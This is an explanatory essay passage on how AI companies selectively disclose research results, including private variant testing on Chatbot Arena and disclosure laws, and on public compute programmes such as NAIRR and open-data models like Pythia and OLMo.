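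The study measures how much companies publish, but the distortion in the invented example comes from which results they publish. A company that stays silent releases confirmations and refutations at the same rate, zero, so outsiders learn nothing from its silence but aren't misled by it. A company that publishes many papers but leaves out the embarrassing results can distort the public evidence more.

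The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, such as what data it trained a model on and what it paid the workers who labelled the data. In the first edition, ten companies scored 37 on average, and the best scored just over 50, according to The Atlantic's *We Don't Actually Know If AI Is Taking Over Everything* (2023). The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, when Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) accused the industry of withholding key information.

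The fall is partly due to changes in the index, since the 2025 edition had new questions and scored some companies for the first time. But the low scores for training data and compute fit what Epoch AI has found in trying to estimate the size of training runs. The index covers facts about released models and how companies build and sell them, so a company could score well without publishing any failed experiments.

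### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of selective disclosure come from a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with a formula like the one used to rate chess players:

P(users prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

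A 50-point lead therefore means that users choose the stronger model about 57% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited data on about 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate image leaderboard. The conference version of the paper adds that Meta released one model after testing the 27 variants, and that this model reached second place. Google had ten variants between January and March. The team found no academic laboratory that had tested a model privately.

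Singh's team could not see the hidden scores, so it simulated them. In the simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives an inconsistent figure of about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between variants. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

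Most of the disagreement is about whether the variants differ in quality. If they are all equally good, the best score is due to luck. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's figure. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the luckiest of 27 would score about 22 points too high. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck alone would produce.

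The team also ran two tests on the live site. In one, it submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, as LMArena pointed out. In the other, two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the versions probably did perform differently, but one pair can't show how much variants usually differ.

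LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, and that a company that picks the best of several different variants ends up with a model users prefer. The second point justifies releasing the chosen model, but not hiding the other scores. If company A tests 27 variants and company B tests one, their published scores can't show which company usually builds better models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that LMArena skipped this point in its first reply.

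The chosen variant may also differ from the model that people get. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025), and they added the downloadable version separately.

The rules have changed since, but the scores of unreleased variants are still private. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, any company may test several variants before a release, subject to capacity, and receives the results privately. The leaderboard marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has enough new votes, which largely corrects for scores that were high by luck. Singh's team had asked for more, including that every score be published permanently and that companies be limited to perhaps three private variants at a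 time.

Private tests give companies users' questions as well as scores. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In the team's experiment, adding such data to a model's fine-tuning raised its win rate against a small Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge, so it doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

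Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. The team disclosed this, and it had started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors. Cohere therefore had something to gain from the findings, but LMArena does not dispute that companies tested many variants in private. It disputes the size of the effect and the claim that its rules are unfair.

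### "We tried that and it does not scale"

Some unpublished results reach academics as remarks from company employees, usually that a laboratory has already tried an idea and it doesn't scale. Such a remark is evidence, since the speaker may know about an experiment that nobody outside could run. Its strength depends on how carefully the laboratory ran the experiment, which the listener usually can't find out.

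Suppose again that 40% of academic ideas hold at frontier scale. A careful test rejects 90% of the ideas that don't hold and wrongly rejects 10% of those that do. If an idea fails that test, the chance that it holds drops from 40% to 7%. A hasty test, with one seed and no tuning, might still reject 90% of the bad ideas but also 40% of the good ones. An idea that fails this test still has a 23% chance of holding. A remark that an idea failed could refer to either test, and a doctoral student deciding how to spend two years would treat 7% and 23% quite differently.

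Muon needed Moonshot AI's two changes to keep its advantage in larger models, so it would probably have failed a hasty test. A laboratory that stopped before making those changes could have honestly said that Muon didn't scale. HybridNorm, which broke down in Zhao's larger models, might also have worked with a different recipe. Zhao's team published the recipe it used, so other researchers can look for the cause, which they couldn't do if the failure were unpublished.

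People inside companies are also freer to talk about some results than others. An employee who knows that an idea works has a good reason to keep quiet, because saying so would give away a useful secret. Mentioning a failure does the company less harm. Conversation may therefore make academic ideas look worse than they are, even if published papers make them look better. Hearing from three people that an idea failed doesn't help much if all three heard about the same run.

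When a laboratory employee says that a method was tried and didn't work, academics can learn more by asking how large the model was, whether anyone tuned the method, and whether it did worse than the standard one or broke down. The employee may be able to answer some of these questions without revealing anything valuable. If the answers suggest that the method broke down for lack of tuning, it may be worth trying again at several small model sizes. Otherwise, the remark is best treated as a reason to run a small test first, not as a refutation that a paper could cite.

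### Reasons to keep results private

Companies publish a great deal, including unfavourable results. They release system cards (long reports on a model's abilities and risks) with many of their main models, and they run large safety research programmes. OpenAI's researchers published an analysis of emergent misalignment showing how training could make OpenAI's own models behave badly. Anthropic let METR disclose a flaw in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Without this work, outsiders would know much less about frontier systems.

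Security concerns can also justify secrecy. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to make one, and a detailed recipe for a more capable model could help developers who take fewer precautions. But most of the results in the invented example don't raise these concerns. Revealing that a new optimiser fails to beat AdamW at a trillion parameters would do little harm. That result goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Writing it up takes time, publishing it would save competitors from making the same mistake, and the people who ran the test have moved on.

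Academics also leave many null results unpublished, for the same ordinary reasons as the laboratories. Annie Franco and colleagues followed 221 social science experiments and reported in *Science* in 2014 that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Most of the difference arose because researchers never wrote up the null results. The same probably happens in machine learning, where a student whose new method loses to a well-tuned baseline seldom gets a paper out of it.

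Selective publication by academics also affects the companies, since they choose which academic ideas to test from a literature full of lucky results. Unpublished academic failures are easier for others to discover than unpublished company failures. Another university group can repeat a small experiment for a few hundred dollars, but only another company can repeat one at frontier scale, and that company may not publish its result either.

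### What disclosure laws require

For several years, laboratories' promises to publish safety information were voluntary. In April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it appeared to have promised the US government and international summits. That August, British politicians accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*).

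California has since made some of this compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks, along with summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may remove trade secrets but must explain what kind of information they removed and why. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

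The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also document how they trained and tested each model and show this to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

These laws make it harder for a company to release a frontier model without disclosing its most serious risks. They do not require the company to reveal that it tested an academic finding, that an optimiser failed at scale, or that 26 other variants did worse on a leaderboard. A law that did would resemble the US rules for clinical trials, under which sponsors of many drug trials must register them publicly and post the results, usually within a year of finishing, whether or not the drug worked. Even so, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only about 41% of the trials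 they checked had reported on time. AI experiments would be harder to cover than drug trials, since a laboratory may run thousands of small tests a month and nobody has defined which of them a law should cover.

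## What would pooled public compute change?

If a company tests an academic idea on a large model and never publishes the result, others can learn it only by running the test themselves on a large cluster. Disclosure laws don't require companies to publish such tests, so some researchers want governments to build or rent clusters that universities and nonprofits can share.

### The advocates' case

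Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford HAI, told the American business programme Marketplace that even the best-resourced universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs. He fears that if five companies do all the leading work, nobody will do research that doesn't promise a profit. He cites GPS, MRI and the internet as products of publicly funded research. These show that public research can pay off, but universities didn't have to catch up with an industry that was already spending far more in any of those cases.

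Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and releases its own models, cares more about independence. She thinks AI companies may avoid publishing research that could bring regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did with lung cancer, and she wants research that needs no help or money from them. Hanna Hajishirzi, a professor at the University of Washington who works with the Allen Institute for AI, wants fully open models that many groups can study together. She says most federal supercomputers aren't optimised for cutting-edge AI, so the government will have to build new ones and probably subsidise commercial providers.

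### What a cluster can buy

The table converts clusters of H100s into compute, assuming one project uses the whole cluster for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Rental is priced at $2 per GPU-hour.

| GPUs | Compute | Rental | Compared with Grok 4 | What it could train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | $0.4 million | 1,600 times less | 13 models with 7 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each |
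| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.3 million | 160 times less | Five models the size of Chinchilla |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $43 million | 16 times less | One model with about 1.5 times GPT-4's estimated compute |

With 100 GPUs, a group can settle causal questions about 7-billion-parameter models by training them with and without some ingredient and repeating each run with several seeds. With 1,000 GPUs, it can repeat the kind of comparison DeepMind made between Chinchilla and Gopher, and check whether an academic idea still works at 70 billion parameters. With 10,000, it could study a model like the frontier systems of 2023 with full knowledge of the training data. None of these budgets is enough to settle causal claims about the frontier systems of 2026. Even on 10,000 H100s, training the two models needed for a comparison, each with Grok 4's compute, would take eight years.

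Results from a cluster 160 times too small to train Grok 4 could still mislead, so the best use of one is probably to train models at several increasing sizes and extrapolate from the trend. Suppose a group with 1,000 GPUs trains two competing methods at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The eight runs take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and leave more than a quarter of the compute budget for extra seeds at the smaller sizes. The group then has to extrapolate by a factor of 500 to reach Grok 4, compared with 24,000 for the group with four H100s. A factor of 500 is still large, and Heineman's much shorter extrapolation missed one benchmark score badly.

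### The American programme

The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024. Existing supercomputing centres set aside time for it, and companies contribute cloud credits, software and access to their models. It approved 350 projects from more than 600 requests in the first year (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). By the second anniversary it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Allen and Taufer put the total at about 900 teams and educators after two and a half years.

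Dahan (2026) explains in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* that researchers apply with a request of up to three pages. At least two reviewers read each request in a roughly monthly cycle, and a committee with members from every provider matches the successful ones to machines. Applicants hear back within three months. Those who are successful must use their computing time within a year and make their results public. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to stay hidden from the companies, which partly addresses Biderman's worry.

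Georgetown University's research centre CSET calculated in 2024 that all of the NAIRR pilot's machines together equalled about 5,000 H100s and could train GPT-4 in 64 days at full utilisation. But 87.5% of that capacity came from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge that has since shut down. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article by a company that sells grant-writing software, still gave CSET's total as the current capacity in September 2026. Dahan's list from January 2026 includes 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation at five sites. One project using all of them for 90 days could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but other scientists use these machines too.

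The programme also relies on voluntary contributions. By the time of Dahan's talk, those from Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services were paused. Congress has not made the programme permanent, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* lists coordinating providers, running a single portal and training users among the centre's tasks. The award therefore pays for coordination and support rather than chips. The centre will spend its first two years setting up an operating framework and working on the portal, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

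New hardware arrived separately in November 2026, when the University of Texas opened Horizon, part of a facility that costs about $457 million. Horizon has 4,000 GPUs and ranks 24th among the world's supercomputers, and FOX 7 Austin's *UT Austin launches Horizon, the nation's most powerful academic supercomputer* (2026) calls it the highest-ranked academic system in the country. Its chips are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic of training, so Horizon is close to the 10,000-GPU row of the table. But it also has to serve researchers who model floods, power grids and diseases.

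### Other schemes

The table compares NAIRR with the other main public schemes. Grace Hopper chips combine a processor with a GPU of the H100 generation.

| Scheme | Size | Money | Who gets time | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | 1,360 H100-class GPUs in January 2026, plus Horizon's 4,000 newer ones | $35 million for operations, about $457 million for Horizon's facility | US researchers, by short peer-reviewed requests | About 900 teams supported |
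| CalCompute, California | No cluster yet | Planning only | Undecided | An assessment of the state's needs, in preparation |
| Empire AI, New York | 96 H100s, with 288 Blackwell GPUs announced in 2025 | More than $400 million, public and private | Researchers at member institutions | First machine in use since 2024 |
| AI Research Resource, United Kingdom | 5,448 Grace Hopper chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel GPUs in Cambridge | £225 million for the Bristol machine | UK researchers, through public calls | Both machines running since 2025 |
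| AI factories, European Union | 19 sites chosen by late 2025, the largest with about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips | About €10 billion for supercomputers and factories, 2021 to 2027 | Researchers and companies, through separate calls | Largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 |

If a single project had Europe's largest machine to itself for 90 days, it could do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The British machine in Bristol could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in the same time, a little less than GPT-4's training took. Britain has promised to multiply its capacity by 20 by 2030, and the EU plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. On paper, some European researchers have better public hardware than most Americans, but they share these machines with scientists in other fields, and the AI factories are meant to help start-ups as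 well as academics.

California is furthest behind. Its 2025 frontier AI law created a consortium to plan CalCompute, and in December 2026 the consortium was still preparing its statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The state's universities and community colleges are discussing their own AI computing (KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*).

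NSF has also offered $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. The federal money will pay for coordination and training, while NSF expects universities, states, companies and philanthropists to contribute the computers. This could provide a lot of compute on a small public budget, but it will be easier in regions with rich universities and donors.

### Models with public training data

Public and nonprofit money has already produced large models whose whole history is open to inspection, which no frontier company sells. Companies such as Meta have released weights but not the training text. The projects in the table have released the training text or the means to reconstruct it, along with the training code and checkpoints from during training. The table's compute figures are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token, and they cover only the final training run.

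| Model | Developer | Largest version | Training text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2023 | EleutherAI | 12 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| OLMo 2, 2025 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Apertus, 2025 | Swiss federal universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Apertus is an example of what researchers can train on a public supercomputer when its owners give one project a large share of it. The Swiss team trained the model on about 4,000 of the Grace Hopper chips in Alps, the national supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. Training would take about six weeks on that many chips at 40% utilisation. Apertus still used roughly 1/80 of the training compute of Grok 4.

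Pythia is far smaller but more useful for experiments, because EleutherAI designed it for them. It comes in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints of each model. In the paper that introduced the models, Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the training text and retrained the models from checkpoints saved at that point. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping on a standard test, and their general language ability barely changed. Because everything else about the runs was the same, the edited text must have caused the difference. Nobody outside a company could do this with a closed model, or with an open-weight model released without its training data. Repeating the last 7% of training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes only about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or six days on four H100s.

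In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text of some of the models. These filtered models still lacked knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, and they kept their other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

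Each of O'Brien's models took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, which four H100s could do in five and a half months. Like the hypothetical puzzle-book experiment, this was a causal test of one training ingredient, and it establishes that filtering the training data works at 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger model might infer the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge, and only a larger experiment can test that. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat the experiment at 70 billion parameters.

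### Spreading or concentrating the time

How the schemes divide compute time matters as much as their size. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised NAIRR one million H100-hours (NSF), or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If 900 teams shared them equally, each would get about 1,100 hours, a thirteenth of what the group with four H100s uses in 150 days. A single team given all the hours could train a model as large as the largest OLMo model, but would have little left for the experiments that normally precede such a run.

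Three advocates of public compute, two of them computer science professors, raised this objection in MIT Technology Review's *Three ways the US could help universities compete with tech companies* (2024). They expected NAIRR's resources to be spread thinly even with full funding, and suggested that concentrating on a few selected projects could reduce the problem. NSF has moved a little in that direction. Antypas listed among the lessons of the first year that the largest projects may need consortia, and one partnership gives selected teams access to thousands of GPUs at the Texas facility, according to Granted. Other concentrated awards have gone to applied science. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for work on drugs, new materials and chip design (AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025)).

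There are good reasons to spread pooled compute across many small awards. Most kinds of claim about frontier systems can be tested without training a model, and hundreds of small awards will test more of them than one large award. A committee that backs a single large project can also back the wrong one. But small awards don't necessarily reach the people who need them most. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the time on national machines between 2014 and 2023. India has a similar problem. A vice-chancellor quoted in Mint says academia's share of the country's subsidised GPUs has been very small, and wants every research grant to include a fixed number of GPU-hours.

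A scheme can combine the two approaches by training models centrally and sharing them widely. Voltage Park's million hours could cover about 60 models of the size O'Brien's team trained, for example a standard recipe and 19 variations of its training text, with three seeds each. Any group with a few GPUs could then compare the finished models, as hundreds of groups have done with Pythia. This takes more planning, because people have to agree on the 19 variations, and the teams that would have received their own hours no longer get any for their own projects.

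### Slow machines and scarce staff

NSF awarded the money for the Texas facility in July 2024, and Horizon opened 28 months later. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, it grew about 43-fold in that time. Horizon's predecessor ran for more than seven years, and at the same rate compute would grow about 78,000-fold in seven years. No public machine can keep up with that growth just by being large when it is ordered.

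Governments can buy faster than this. The US Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD agreed to build Lux, which has more than 4,000 GPUs, a little over a year before it opened in November 2026 (TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). But half of its time goes to the government's own AI-for-science programme and the rest is for sale, which leaves less room for academics. Renting is faster still, but a company can withdraw its offer, as the pauses at NAIRR show. The delay also matters less for experiments than for competition. Researchers still use the Pythia models more than three years after their release, because a controlled comparison stays valid when larger models appear.

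Skilled people may be harder to find than chips, since somebody has to port the code, keep a run going on a thousand GPUs and tune the hyperparameters. NSF has paid a supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh to assign a staff member to each of 30 NAIRR projects there (PSC). Allen and Taufer think researchers' time, more than money alone, is the scarce resource, since faculty at poorer universities must write proposals and manage grants with little help.

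Granted goes further and says that NAIRR's main constraint was the lack of an obvious place to apply and of someone to ask when a job failed, and never the shortage of GPUs. It offers no data for this, and it sells help with applications. Its comparison of budgets is more persuasive. The year NSF funded the operations centre, it also cut the planned number of graduate fellowships from nearly 2,600 to 1,500. Renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days costs $4.3 million, which would pay 21 engineers $200,000 each for a year. A project that has the chips but not the engineers will probably waste much of the compute.

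### Buying access instead

Public money could also buy researchers access to existing models. At one cent per answer, $4.3 million pays for 430 million answers from a frontier model, enough to rule out more than 140 different behaviours at a rate of one in a million. For measuring how often a behaviour occurs, or showing that it occurs at all, this is a much better use of the money than a cluster, and it lets researchers study the frontier system itself. But it leaves causal questions about training unanswered, and the companies keep control of the models.

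Pooled compute would also let academics study large open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, takes up about two terabytes at the usual precision, so it needs at least 25 H100s just to hold it. Few university groups have that many, but each group needs the model only for short periods, so they could share one. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project at Northeastern University, is meant to let scientists examine and alter the internals of such models on shared machines, including a NAIRR cluster in Illinois. Renting 32 H100s for a year would cost about $560,000. Researchers who share a model this way can study the internals of a system close to the frontier, but they still can't verify what data it was trained on.
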